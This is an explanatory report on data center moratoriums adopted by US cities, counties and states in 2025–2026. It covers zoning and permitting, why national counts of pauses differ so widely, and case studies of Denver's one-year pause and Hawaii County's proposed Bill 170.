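# Local data center moratoriums in US cities and counties, October 2026

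## What a data center moratorium is and how the pauses began

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications to build one. In the United States, city councils and county boards adopt most moratoriums, often for six months or a year. Officials usually want time to write rules for the very large facilities developers now propose, because local land-use codes predate them. Few places had paused data centers before 2025. In 2026 the practice spread to most states, New York's governor ordered a statewide moratorium, and two members of Congress proposed a national one.

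### What a data center contains

Thomae (2026), in *Data centers face moratorium fever from NC local governments*, dates the first data centers to the 1940s, when electronic computers appeared, and counts at least 93 now operating in North Carolina. Servers sit in tall metal racks, and cables link them to one another and to the outside network. Almost all the electricity a server draws becomes heat, so the building needs fans, chillers or pipes of liquid to remove it, and many cooling systems consume water. Batteries and diesel generators supply power when the grid fails. The largest sites also need substations to lower the voltage of incoming power to a usable level. Memphis's draft moratorium includes much of this equipment in its list of what large data centers need, Greenwood reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

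Artificial intelligence changed the scale of data centers. An older server building can pass for an office or a warehouse, but the new "hyperscale" campuses have electrical loads comparable to heavy industry. In *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a working paper on local pauses and their legal basis, Michael Bommarito, a legal researcher affiliated with Stanford, describes the typical campus as a facility of 100 megawatts (MW) or more on several hundred acres. One building may cover 250,000 square feet and draw 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to 50 times the figure for an ordinary commercial building. At that rate, the building draws 50 to 100 MW. Cooling equipment and generators produce continuous outdoor noise of 75 to 85 decibels. The finished facility may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers, about as many as a supermarket.

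Planners state size in megawatts because floor area is a poor guide to what a data center needs. A megawatt measures the rate at which a facility draws power, which largely determines how much equipment the utility must build, how many backup generators the site needs and how much heat the cooling system must remove. The law firm Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) puts a 50 MW facility at a minimum of about 150,000 square feet, but a building of that size filled with older, less densely packed racks would draw far less power. Some laws use megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical capacity that is close to the megawatt figure for a data center. Seattle set its threshold at 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. At that ratio, a 50 MW facility would equal the load of about 40,000 homes, and a 1,383 MW project in Saline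 Township, Michigan, would equal that of more than a million.

### How a project gets approved

A developer needs permission to use the land, permission to build and a supply of electricity, and different bodies usually grant them.

Developers get permission to use land under local zoning law, which divides territory into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. States hold the power to regulate land and delegate it to cities, counties and townships. If data centers are a permitted use in a district, a project that meets the written standards, such as those for height and distance from the property line, is entitled to approval. Planning staff check the drawings, and the elected council may never vote. If data centers are a conditional use, a board or council decides case by case, often after a public hearing, and can attach conditions. If a site's zoning doesn't allow data centers either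 way, the developer can ask the council to rezone it or to approve a planned development, which is zoning written for that one site.

Many zoning codes do not mention data centers, so officials must decide whether a proposal counts as a warehouse, an office or light industry. A hyperscale campus fits none of these well. Bommarito found that this gap is the reason local governments cite most often for a moratorium. It also explains some of the public anger, since residents may learn of a project only after staff have classified it as something the code already permits.

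Some local governments have changed how they approve data centers instead of pausing them. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that state law did not let it impose a blanket moratorium, so it ended data centers' status as a permitted use and began requiring a special exception for each project. Anchorage, Alaska, also chose conditional approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes an ordinance there that confines data centers to commercial and industrial zones, requires developers to show that the utility has enough capacity, and sets standards for noise and visual screening.

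Building permits come later. Officials issue them after checking plans against the construction code, and lawyers call such approvals ministerial because they leave little room for judgment. State permits for wetlands, air emissions or stormwater can be discretionary, meaning the agency weighs the merits. Separately, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and the utility or a state regulator decides who pays for grid upgrades.

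### How a pause differs from a ban or a refusal

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary halt that accompanies an active planning process and addresses identified concerns. Mason, Michigan, adopted a 90-day pause and lifted it after less than five weeks, after creating a new zoning district for technology uses. A government that stops processing applications without a vote may cause the same delay, but it lacks the hearings and written findings that help a formal moratorium survive in court.

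A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no end date. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent data center ban in September 2026, according to Urbano (2026) in *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local rules. A local government can adopt a moratorium first and a ban later. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. A moratorium can also be a compromise between council members who disagree about a ban. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the council of Prince George's County, Maryland, told Spotlight PA (2026) that she had always supported a full ban, and that a two-year moratorium "was what the council could agree on."

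A moratorium is broader than the denial of one project because it stops a whole category of applications, including those nobody has filed yet. Morton (2026) reports in *The Rack Report*, a law firm's newsletter on the industry, that city councils in Arizona unanimously rejected major AI data center proposals. Such a vote decides only the application before the council and leaves the zoning code unchanged, so another developer can apply under the same rules.

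A utility can halt construction without any change in land-use law. From 2023 to 2025, the electric company AEP Ohio refused new connection requests from very large customers, then began accepting them again under revised terms. During that period, a developer could hold every local permit and still have no electricity. Newspapers and lawyers also call this a moratorium, but no elected body votes on it, and it concerns grid capacity rather than noise, water or neighborhood character.

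### From scattered pauses to a national movement

AEP Ohio's refusal came when local pauses were still rare. Bommarito's inventory lists about a dozen moratoriums dated 2023 or 2024, 59 dated 2025, and 130 dated January through April 2026, when the inventory ends. These counts include some proposals and a few pauses that cover only solar farms or battery storage, but more than nine in ten entries mention data centers, and the increase is too steep for these inclusions to explain.

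Marshall County, Indiana, adopted the state's first data center moratorium in February 2025, a two-year halt that also covered large solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. Douglas County, Georgia, adopted a 90-day moratorium in March. In July DeKalb County, on the edge of Atlanta, paused data centers for 100 days in response to a proposed campus of about 95 acres. It cited generator exhaust, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electric rates. In Michigan, the pauses began in November 2025 with Pittsfield and Howell townships. A developer had proposed a $1 billion campus in Howell, backed by the technology company Meta, on more than 1,000 acres, but withdrew its rezoning request after the township adopted a six-month pause. By April 2026 Bommarito counted 34 Michigan communities with pauses adopted or pending.

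The idea reached Congress on March 25, 2026, when Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who had announced the bill with Sanders, introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. A site of any size is covered if it develops or runs AI models at scale. Other sites are covered if they exceed 20 megawatts and either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or use liquid cooling.

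The bill sets no end date for the halt, which would last until Congress passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and ensure that data centers neither raise consumers' electricity bills nor harm the environment. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. Affected communities would gain the power to approve or reject each project. Most of the bill's findings concern AI itself, from job losses to human extinction, and they barely mention land use. Counties, by contrast, usually justify their pauses with concerns such as substations, wells and noise. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report, judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

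Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium. Its legislature passed one on large data centers that would have run until November 2027, but Gov. Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. Mills objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town that she said needed the jobs. She did not oppose a pause in itself.

Some local governments rejected, shelved or rescinded pauses. On June 2, a council committee in Louisville, Kentucky, shelved a proposed six-month pause, which its chair, Andrew Owen, called an "absolute last resort." Route Fifty's *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026) reports that Bowling Green's council rejected a moratorium after the mayor argued against closing off economic opportunities. Cheyenne, Wyoming, declined to adopt one after a long public hearing. Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 in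 May for a one-year pause, apparently the first by a Texas county, and rescinded it two weeks later after a developer sued.

Larger cities joined in June. Charlotte, North Carolina, unanimously approved a 150-day pause on June 8. Four companies had sought to build five data centers in Seattle with a combined maximum draw of 369 MW, equal to about a third of the city's daily energy use. Two of the companies withdrew, but residents and activists sent more than 54,000 letters to City Hall. The Seattle council voted 9–0 for a pause on June 9, and the mayor signed the measure on June 11. Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) halts for one year the filing, acceptance, processing and approval of applications to establish or expand a data center, or to convert a building into one. It took effect as an emergency law and includes a work plan for the pause.

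Councilmember Debora Juarez described the vote as "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said she would stop their development entirely if she could. The Seattle Times opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) focused on that remark and called the pause symbolic politics with real costs. The criticism has some force, because a moratorium rests on the claim that the government is still studying the question. But the ordinance's work plan is better evidence than Juarez's remark, and it suggests that Seattle was still studying it.

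New York followed on July 14 with the first statewide pause. On June 4, the legislature had voted 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly for a broader bill that would impose a one-year halt on permits for data centers above 20 MW. Gov. Kathy Hochul instead signed Executive Order No. 62, which covers facilities of 50 MW or more. The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting to connect to the state's grid as of May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

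The order stops only one agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, from processing discretionary permits for covered projects whose applications were not complete by July 14. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Local zoning decisions and building permits continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that a large project may therefore still go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the department.

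Hochul has said the pause will last up to about a year, but the order contains no deadline. The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service finishes an industry-wide environmental study covering energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. As of December 2, 2026, the legislature's stricter bill had not yet reached the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

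Other governors hesitated to copy New York, but counties and cities moved ahead. By early August, at least one local government in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). That summer, Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month halt with a 25 MW threshold. Urbano's briefing for the week of September 14 listed eight new moratoriums. Many early pauses had responded to a particular proposal, but by then some governments were acting before any developer had applied. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch 2026) called this change a new phase in data center politics.

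Places that acted on data center moratoriums in October 2026 included Denver, Loveland and Berthoud in Colorado; Hawaii's Big Island; South El Monte, California; Milwaukee, Wisconsin; Alachua, Florida; Memphis, Tennessee; and Lexington, Kentucky. Many of their votes needed further approval. ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), published on October 7, counted nearly 500 communities that already had a pause or ban.

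## How many communities have paused data centers

National counts of data center moratoriums published in the summer and early fall of 2026 range from 76 to nearly 700. These counts come from news organizations, advocacy groups and companies, and no public agency keeps a national list. Most of the difference comes from what each compiler counts as a pause and how thoroughly it searched.

Scripps News reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties "have passed a moratorium or banned data centers." The total includes both temporary pauses, even those as short as 90 days, and permanent bans, but not proposals that haven't passed. It may also include places whose moratoriums had expired by October, since the definition doesn't require a moratorium to still be in force.

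The Scripps figure for October differs from all the other national counts, three of which had passed 500 by August. The lower Scripps figure is therefore not evidence that communities were lifting their pauses.

### Who is counting

The Information, a technology news site, compiled the count whose definition is closest to Scripps's. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported its total at the end of June as more than 300 temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. The Information based its count on legal documents and local news stories, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*.

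By August 10 the total exceeded 500. Stan (2026) reported in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* that more than 150 local bans passed in July, which explains most of the increase. The rest may be pauses from late June or older ones that The Information had missed. The August total may also use a looser definition, since Stan describes it as places "banning or restricting" data centers.

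Heatmap News, which covers climate and energy, counts restrictive laws instead of places. FracTracker Alliance, which maps oil, gas and data center development, keeps an even broader list of bans, moratoriums, zoning updates and other restrictive ordinances, some of them only proposed. Tilton (2026) analyzed that list for the rural news site The Daily Yonder in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, instead used records from GatherGov, a company that follows the meetings, agendas and minutes of more than 9,000 places.

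Other counts are much lower. The newsletter Interconnected has a public dashboard of active moratoriums, which its writer built with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, launched a tracker that includes failed attempts, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* gives only a minimum for late July.

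| Count | Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito's inventory | April | About 200 | Moratoriums adopted or proposed since 2023 |
| Interconnected | April | 55 | Active moratoriums |
| The Information, via Chang | Late June | More than 300 | Bans and moratoriums since 2023 |
| Brookings | July 28 | At least 100 | Localities that approved a moratorium |
| Interconnected | August | 183 | Active moratoriums |
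| National League of Cities, via Route Fifty | August | At least 76 | Local governments that attempted a moratorium or ban |
| The Information, via Stan | August 10 | More than 500 | Jurisdictions banning or restricting data centers |
| Heatmap News, via Stan | August 10 | More than 530 | Restrictive local laws |
| FracTracker, via Tilton | August | Nearly 700 | Bans, moratoriums and zoning updates, enacted or proposed |
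| GatherGov, via Adhikari | September 10 | 632 | Jurisdictions that recently paused construction |
| Scripps News, via ABC 10 News | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban |

*300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, published by Tom's Hardware in mid-October, put the total at more than 300, although the outlet had reported more than 500 two months earlier. The lower figure may be an older total, since it is close to The Information's from June, or it may reflect a narrower definition.

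### Why the totals differ

Some lists include measures that no government has passed. In spring 2026 Interconnected's tracker listed 69 jurisdictions, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* described all 69 as blocking new construction. By the article's own count, only 54 were doing so, 50 with active pauses and four with permanent bans. The rest were three proposals and others still under discussion or already expired. Deseret News (2026) also counted broadly, reporting in May that state and local "efforts to enact moratoriums or bans" had grown from eight to 78 in a year.

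Michigan's totals differ for the same reason. Bommarito counted 34 communities there, including some with pauses still pending, while News From The States reported in May that roughly 20 had paused construction.

Without proposals, FracTracker's count is closer to the others. Tilton found that local governments had enacted 84% of the nearly 700 measures, or about 590. That number still includes zoning updates, so it can count towns that allow data centers under stricter standards as well as towns that forbid them. The National League of Cities lists these zoning updates separately and found that at least 28 governments had passed them.

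Compilers must also decide whether to count state actions. Texas Gov. Greg Abbott told state agencies to halt data center approvals pending audits of power and water demand, and Interconnected counts this as a statewide pause alongside New York's. But the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the directive "all hat and no cattle," and Stan noted that it has no fixed end date and isn't backed by a law.

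Pauses drop off a list of active ones when they expire. Greenwood reported that Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August, so it would leave such a list in December unless the city extended it. But expiry explains little of the gap between Interconnected's 183 and The Information's 500 in August. The Information found more than 150 bans from July alone, and few of those could have expired within weeks. Many pauses from the spring, when six months was a common length, would also still have been in effect. If The Information's count is roughly right, Interconnected's dashboard missed many places.

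Counts can easily miss small governments, because a township board's vote may get no press coverage. Route Fifty reported that Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center counted almost 40 local governments in Georgia that had approved moratoriums. That is more than half as many as the National League of Cities counted nationwide.

The counts for early summer differ even more. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post from the cooling company Iceotope, reports 42 local bans between June 2 and July 29. Heatmap found nearly 190 restrictive laws between June 1 and early August. Heatmap's broader category and slightly longer period explain some of the difference, but the Iceotope post also describes its 42 as "a working list rather than a census."

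Counting extensions as new moratoriums can count the same community more than once. Larimer County, Colorado, extended an existing pause in February 2026 to August 25, then extended it again in July to February 25, 2027. A count of votes could include the county three times, although it is only one community. On November 9, after the elections, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027, and the next day Boise, Idaho, adopted a new one, Greenwood reported. Both votes made news as restrictions on data centers, but only Boise's increased the number of communities with a moratorium.

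### One pause under different rules

Suppose a town council proposes a moratorium in May and passes it on June 15 for four months. On October 13, two days before the pause would expire, the council extends it to the following April.

Under the Scripps definition, the town counts once from June 15, with or without the extension. It also counts once on a list of active moratoriums such as Interconnected's, but without the extension it would drop off that list in mid-October. The National League of Cities tracker includes attempted moratoriums, so it could list the town as early as May and would keep it there even if the June vote had failed.

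A count of laws, such as Heatmap's, would include the June ordinance and might include the October extension as a second law. In a monthly tally of new pauses, the town belongs in June's total, but a careless compiler could count it again in October. On November 1, the town is therefore one place with one active pause and possibly two laws.

The lists differ even more if the council replaces the pause with permanent zoning standards in April. The town then comes off the list of active moratoriums, but FracTracker's data include zoning updates, so it could add a new entry for the town.

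### Where pauses have spread, and how fast

Heatmap found restrictive laws in 42 states, and The Information found most bans in the Midwest and South. Besides the clusters in Georgia and Michigan, the National League of Cities counted at least 10 jurisdictions each in Illinois and North Carolina that had proposed or passed a moratorium. In May, the Illinois cities of Bloomington and Normal approved six-month pauses; Huron County, Michigan, approved a three-year pause; and Camden County became the first community on Georgia's coast to act, according to News From The States. The Midwest may have more bans partly because of how its states organize local government. Michigan, for example, has many townships that can run their own zoning, so more governments there can pass moratoriums.

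Rural areas account for a quarter of the measures in FracTracker's data, although developers plan two-thirds of new facilities there. Tilton suggests that metropolitan areas acted earlier because they have hosted data centers for longer, and that rural opponents face extra obstacles, such as a lack of local news coverage and secrecy around projects. In June, about 27% of local Facebook groups opposing data centers were also in rural areas. The rural share of measures therefore seems small more because rural areas have few opposition groups than because those groups fail to win votes.

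Both Republican-run and Democratic-run places have banned data centers, according to The Information. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) describes a dispute that cuts across parties and creates unexpected alliances. A Gallup poll that Stan cites found that 71% of Americans oppose data centers in their area, a majority too large to come from one party. These sources do not show how evenly the pauses are split between the parties, and a precise count is difficult because many local council elections are nonpartisan.

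Adoption accelerated in the summer. Bommarito lists 130 entries, including some proposals, for January through April, or about 32 a month. Heatmap counts nearly 190 laws in about ten weeks, or roughly 80 a month, though its category is broader. Urbano's briefing for one week of September lists eight new moratoriums, which would imply about 35 a month, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because a weekly briefing can easily miss votes in small towns.

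### What a count of governments leaves out

Even the larger totals are a small share of local governments. The 632 jurisdictions in GatherGov's count are about 7% of the places it follows, and the United States has more than 38,000 counties, municipalities and townships.

The number of governments with moratoriums is also a poor measure of how many people live under one. Half of Colorado's 12 most populous counties have moratoriums, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*. Alma, a mountain town of a few hundred people, also has one, according to the Colorado Municipal League. A national count of governments gives Alma the same weight as Denver.

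Adding up county populations would overstate how many people the pauses cover. Larimer County's moratorium applies only outside incorporated cities and towns, so it does not cover Loveland, a city in the county that sets its own zoning. A developer could respond to a county pause by looking for land inside a city or asking a city to annex a site. Denver and Broomfield are exceptions because each is both a city and a county, so a single pause can cover all of its territory.

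The totals also don't distinguish a pause on nearly all data centers from one that affects only the largest. According to Iceotope's post, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, lowered its threshold from 100 MW to 1 MW when it adopted an 18-month moratorium. Sarasota County, Florida, paused only projects of 50 MW or more. The totals count each county once, even though a 10 MW facility could go ahead in Sarasota County but not in Santa Fe County.

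Many places have paused data center construction before anyone proposed a project. Larimer County had received no applications for specific sites, and Boise had none for the "mega data centers" its moratorium targets. Such pauses may deter developers, but they add to the national count without stopping a known project. One pause in a county with several large campuses awaiting approval could delay more construction than hundreds in places where no developer has applied. In mid-October, Tom's Hardware reported that local bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027.

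## Deciding whether to pause: Denver and Hawaii's Big Island

A local government can limit data centers before any developer applies, in response to a particular proposal, or after a facility is built and its neighbors complain. Denver paused new data centers in May 2026, a few weeks before a company finished the first phase of a campus in the north of the city. Hawaii County, which covers the Big Island, spent much of the second half of 2026 on a bill to ban large data centers, although no one had applied to build one.

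### Denver: a pause after construction had begun

A project by CoreSite, a data center company based in Denver, led to the city's moratorium. The project's first building, DE3, is at 4900 North Race Street in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood, beside the National Western Stock Show grounds. The Gazette (2026) gives its size as 170,000 square feet, while E&E News' *The data center debate comes to Denver* gives 180,000. CoreSite planned two more buildings there, and the whole complex would cover 590,000 square feet, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*.

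Booth (2026) reported in *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* that the finished campus would draw 65 to 75 MW from the grid of Xcel, the local utility. CoreSite said the first phase would draw about 18 MW. E&E News compared the building's consumption to that of nearly 20,000 homes. That is a lot for one neighborhood but modest for the industry, since even the full campus would draw less than the 100 MW of a typical hyperscale site. If the 18 MW is for DE3 alone, the building draws roughly 100 watts per square foot, half the low end of Bommarito's range for hyperscale buildings.

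Elyria-Swansea and neighboring Globeville had industrial pollution long before CoreSite arrived. Smelters left lead and arsenic in residents' yards, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency later cleaned up under its Superfund program. Interstate 70 also runs through the area. The new building is close to dense housing and a health center. People who live near data centers complain of constant noise, diesel generator exhaust and added strain on scarce water, according to GovTech.

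Residents also objected to how the city approved the project. Denver had no rules or permits specific to data centers, and neighbors said officials approved DE3 without properly notifying them. Three floors of steel were already standing when Colorado Public Radio drew attention to the site in mid-October 2025.

The city had an earlier chance to intervene, when CoreSite asked for tax breaks. Council President Amanda Sandoval later publicly apologized for not stopping the data center at that point, The Gazette reported. Refusing the tax breaks would not have revoked a permit, but the council could have asked for conditions in return for granting them.

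In an October 2025 release, CoreSite described DE3 as partly meeting the need for AI computing, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). The company also said it would expand the campus greatly as demand grew, the Colorado Sun reported. Neither statement addresses the neighbors' complaints about noise and exhaust.

Mayor Mike Johnston and the city council announced on February 23, 2026, that they would seek a moratorium. The next day, residents met with city officials and CoreSite executives. Councilmember Paul Kashmann cited the size of data centers, their demand for power and water, and vague definitions in the zoning code as reasons for a pause. The state legislature was considering two competing bills at the time. One would have given data center builders decades of tax breaks, and the other would have required renewable power and protected other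 customers from rate increases. Both failed, which delayed any statewide rules until 2027 at the earliest and gave cities another reason to act on their own.

Nearly 60 people, many of them from north Denver, signed up to speak before the council voted on May 18. Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction* describes health and water as their main concerns. The one-year moratorium took effect on May 21. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* that it stops the city from accepting, processing or approving zoning permits, site development plans and amendments for data centers. Projects that already had permits and facilities used mainly for telecommunications are exempt. During the year, a working group is to study the effects of data centers and recommend rules on energy, water,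 noise and location.

The exemption for permitted projects covers DE3, so the pause did not stop the building that residents had opposed for about a year. CoreSite completed the first phase in June. But the moratorium does block the campus's two other planned buildings, as Bhakta (2026) noted in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. If DE3 accounts for the first 18 MW, the other two would use 47 to 57 MW, or about three-quarters of the planned load. CoreSite can apply for them again once the pause ends, and the new rules will then determine what it may build.

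Data center opponents cautiously welcomed the vote. Alfonso Espino called it "an important first step" but wanted to "make this moratorium mean something." Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development* quoted a statement arguing that a pause "only matters if it produces binding protections" before the city's next approval. The one-year pause runs until May 2027, so in early December 2026 the city had a little over five months left to write those protections or extend the pause. Denver belongs in the October national count as an existing pause because its council had voted more than four months earlier.

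### The Big Island: a ban before any application

Hawaii County's zoning code prohibits any use it does not list, but it does list "data processing facilities" in districts that mix industry and commerce. Harriman-Pote (2026), in *Hawaiʻi County moves to block data centers*, describes these facilities as places that store digital records on a mainframe computer, a much older technology than a hyperscale campus. A developer could still claim that a hyperscale campus is a data processing facility. In that case, the developer "would just need to apply," according to *Big Island Wants to Ban Large Data Centers* (Cozloff, 2026).

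Councilmember Heather Kimball introduced Bill 170 to rule out that reading. The bill would define data centers separately from data processing facilities and make clear that data centers are not permitted anywhere in the county. Kimball argued that the code already prohibits them because it does not list them, and that federal courts have upheld this approach to zoning.

As introduced, the bill defined a data center as a facility for "industrial-scale" computing that needs more supporting infrastructure than an office, business or public institution usually has. Kimball took the wording from the National Association of Counties. The bill set no size threshold in megawatts or square feet. Big Island Video News' *Hawaiʻi County Council Forwards Data Center Bill To Planning Commissions* (2026) reports that Kimball was open to more detail but worried that a very specific definition would miss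 some future project. But without more detail, planning officials would have to decide what counts as industrial scale, and a developer could dispute their decision.

Supporters' main argument is that the island lacks the resources. Councilmember Michelle Galimba said a data center's needs were "just not appropriate" for what the island has. The Filipino Chronicle's *Hawaii Must Set the Rules Before Large AI Data Centers Arrive* makes a similar case for the whole state, citing isolated island grids, expensive electricity, and limited land and fresh water. An island utility cannot import power from its neighbors when a large customer connects, as mainland utilities often can. The Chronicle asks for public rules rather than a ban, under which officials could reject a bad proposal or approve one whose costs and benefits are transparent and enforceable.

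Some of the objections are about whether large data centers pose a danger at all. Hawaii has no hyperscale data centers, and Cozloff found that the public and officials disagreed on that question. County Planning Director Jeff Darrow told the council in July that people had asked about the permit process but that he knew of no formal request.

Other critics worried that the ban would cover facilities the island needs, according to D'Attaray (2026) in *Hawaii's Big Island Tackles Data Centers and Definitions*. The bill exempts data centers that serve public institutions, such as the one at the University of Hawaii at Hilo, and it would not apply retroactively to the telephone company Hawaiian Telcom's site in Kawaihae. But it would cover a new commercial site like Kawaihae if officials judged it to be industrial scale. Servpac, which runs data centers and so has an interest in the outcome,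 argues in *The future of Data Centers and AI in Hawaii* that shared data centers save energy because they replace hundreds of inefficient server rooms across the state. This argument concerns facilities for local customers, so it supports defining the ban carefully but gives little support for allowing a 100 MW campus.

A council committee held the first hearing on July 7, heard strong public opposition to data centers and voted to send the bill to the county's windward and leeward planning commissions. The windward commission held its second discussion of the bill in early October. By then the bill allowed developers of large data centers to apply for a special use permit, so the proposed ban would in effect make these centers a conditional use.

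Bill 170 was still pending on November 25, when council members were trying to make the ban harder to evade, Harriman-Pote reported in *Hawaiʻi County lawmakers work to make data center ban airtight* (2026). On December 2 the outgoing council took final votes on eight bills, passing six and postponing two, according to Big Island Now's *Hawai‘i County Council wraps up some bills, delays others* (2026). The postponed bills were on sewer rates and affordable housing, so if Bill 170 was among the eight, it passed. Otherwise it falls to the new council, whose members take office on December 7.

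### Acting while a proposal is pending

Aurora, a large suburb east of Denver, debated a moratorium while developers were choosing sites. Vantage Data Centers had proposed its Trident project near residential neighborhoods. Harford (2026) reported in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* that in October the company asked the city to hold off on both new regulations and a moratorium while the company looked for another location. On October 26 the council rejected a moratorium, and residents shouted "shame." Four weeks later the council adopted one that runs through September 2027.

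Vantage gave up its original site because of concerns about the nearby neighborhoods. The company was already looking elsewhere a month before the moratorium passed, so the moratorium cannot be the only cause. Public opposition, and perhaps the prospect of a pause, had changed its plans by then.

The delay also helped Microsoft, which had proposed a 385,000-square-foot data center near 56th Avenue and the E-470 highway, more than twice the size of DE3. The city's review began hours before the council voted, according to Focal News' *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). If the October vote had gone the other way, the application would have arrived after the pause began. By December 1, Microsoft was moving forward despite the moratorium, Harford reported in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*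 (2026).

The company Deep Green withdrew its plan for a data center in downtown Lansing, Michigan, in April 2026, and in July the city council voted 7–1 for a 182-day pause, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Because of the withdrawal, the city had time to write rules without an applicant waiting for an answer. Some residents feared that developers would go to other cities. Jason Brown, who represents the union UA Local 333, said a moratorium "feels like you're just unwilling to hear any new ideas."

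### What each timing can achieve

The main advantage of acting early is legal. A developer is unlikely to have a vested right, meaning a right to finish a project under the old rules, before applying, obtaining permits or starting work. The government can also revise its rules with less harm to developers. If the Big Island's definition proves too broad, the council can amend it without having stopped a project that someone has already paid to design.

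Evidence is harder to come by. LegiScan's *Hawaii Subject* shows that in April 2026 the Hawaii legislature adopted a resolution asking the State Energy Office to convene a working group on how large data centers would affect utilities, customers and natural resources. Bill 170 had its first hearing less than three months later, so the county was considering a ban while the state was only beginning its study. Experience elsewhere can fill part of the gap, because generators are noisy in any state and local politics do not change how much power the equipment draws. But mainland cases cannot establish how much spare capacity the Big Island's grid and water systems have.

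Denver had far more to study than the Big Island. The city already had 50 data centers, according to Councilmember Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, and officials can measure their noise and check their utility bills without relying on a developer's forecasts. Residents of Elyria-Swansea could also point to a specific building and an approval process that had failed to inform them. This evidence came too late to affect DE3. Alessandra Chavira, a community activist, compared the neighborhood's campaign to trying to "build the boat as we're sailing."

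But Denver's case also suggests that a pause can be worthwhile after construction starts. Developers often build large campuses in phases, and a late pause can stop the phases that have no permits yet. What it can stop depends on how far along a project must be to be exempt. In Maryland, Montgomery County's moratorium covers any project without a building permit, according to S&P Global, so it can stop one that has already spent months in earlier stages of review.

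A pending proposal gives officials details they lack when they write a rule early, such as a site, a size and an expected power demand, while they can still influence the result. It also puts them under pressure, because an application can get through during a few weeks of hesitation, as in Aurora, and public debate about new limits gives developers a reason to file quickly.

This risk is the best reason to pause even where nobody has applied. Permanent rules take time. Bill 170 was still unfinished 20 weeks after its first hearing, and a developer could have applied under the existing code in the meantime. Maui County has proposed a pause while it studies the issue. On November 25, its council voted 9–0 to send the moratorium to the planning commissions for Maui, Molokai and Lanai, after members lengthened it from one year to two, according to Maui Now's *Maui County Council refers two-year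 data center moratorium bill to planning commissions* (2026). The moratorium still needs further votes before it takes effect. For a place without applications, a short pause adopted quickly is probably more useful than a long one that takes months to pass.

A moratorium should still be long enough for the local government to write rules. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part, and the slow progress on the Big Island suggests this is a reasonable minimum.

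### Alternatives to a pause

A government that already knows what rules it wants can skip the pause and amend its zoning code. Bill 170 is one example. In Harford County, Maryland, the council was considering a 180-day moratorium when County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed a permanent ban instead. Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reported that in May the council withdrew the moratorium and voted unanimously to treat the ban as emergency legislation. Amending the code directly saves officials from debating the same question twice. But they must settle the definitions using the evidence they have at the start, and any mistake stays in the code until someone corrects it.

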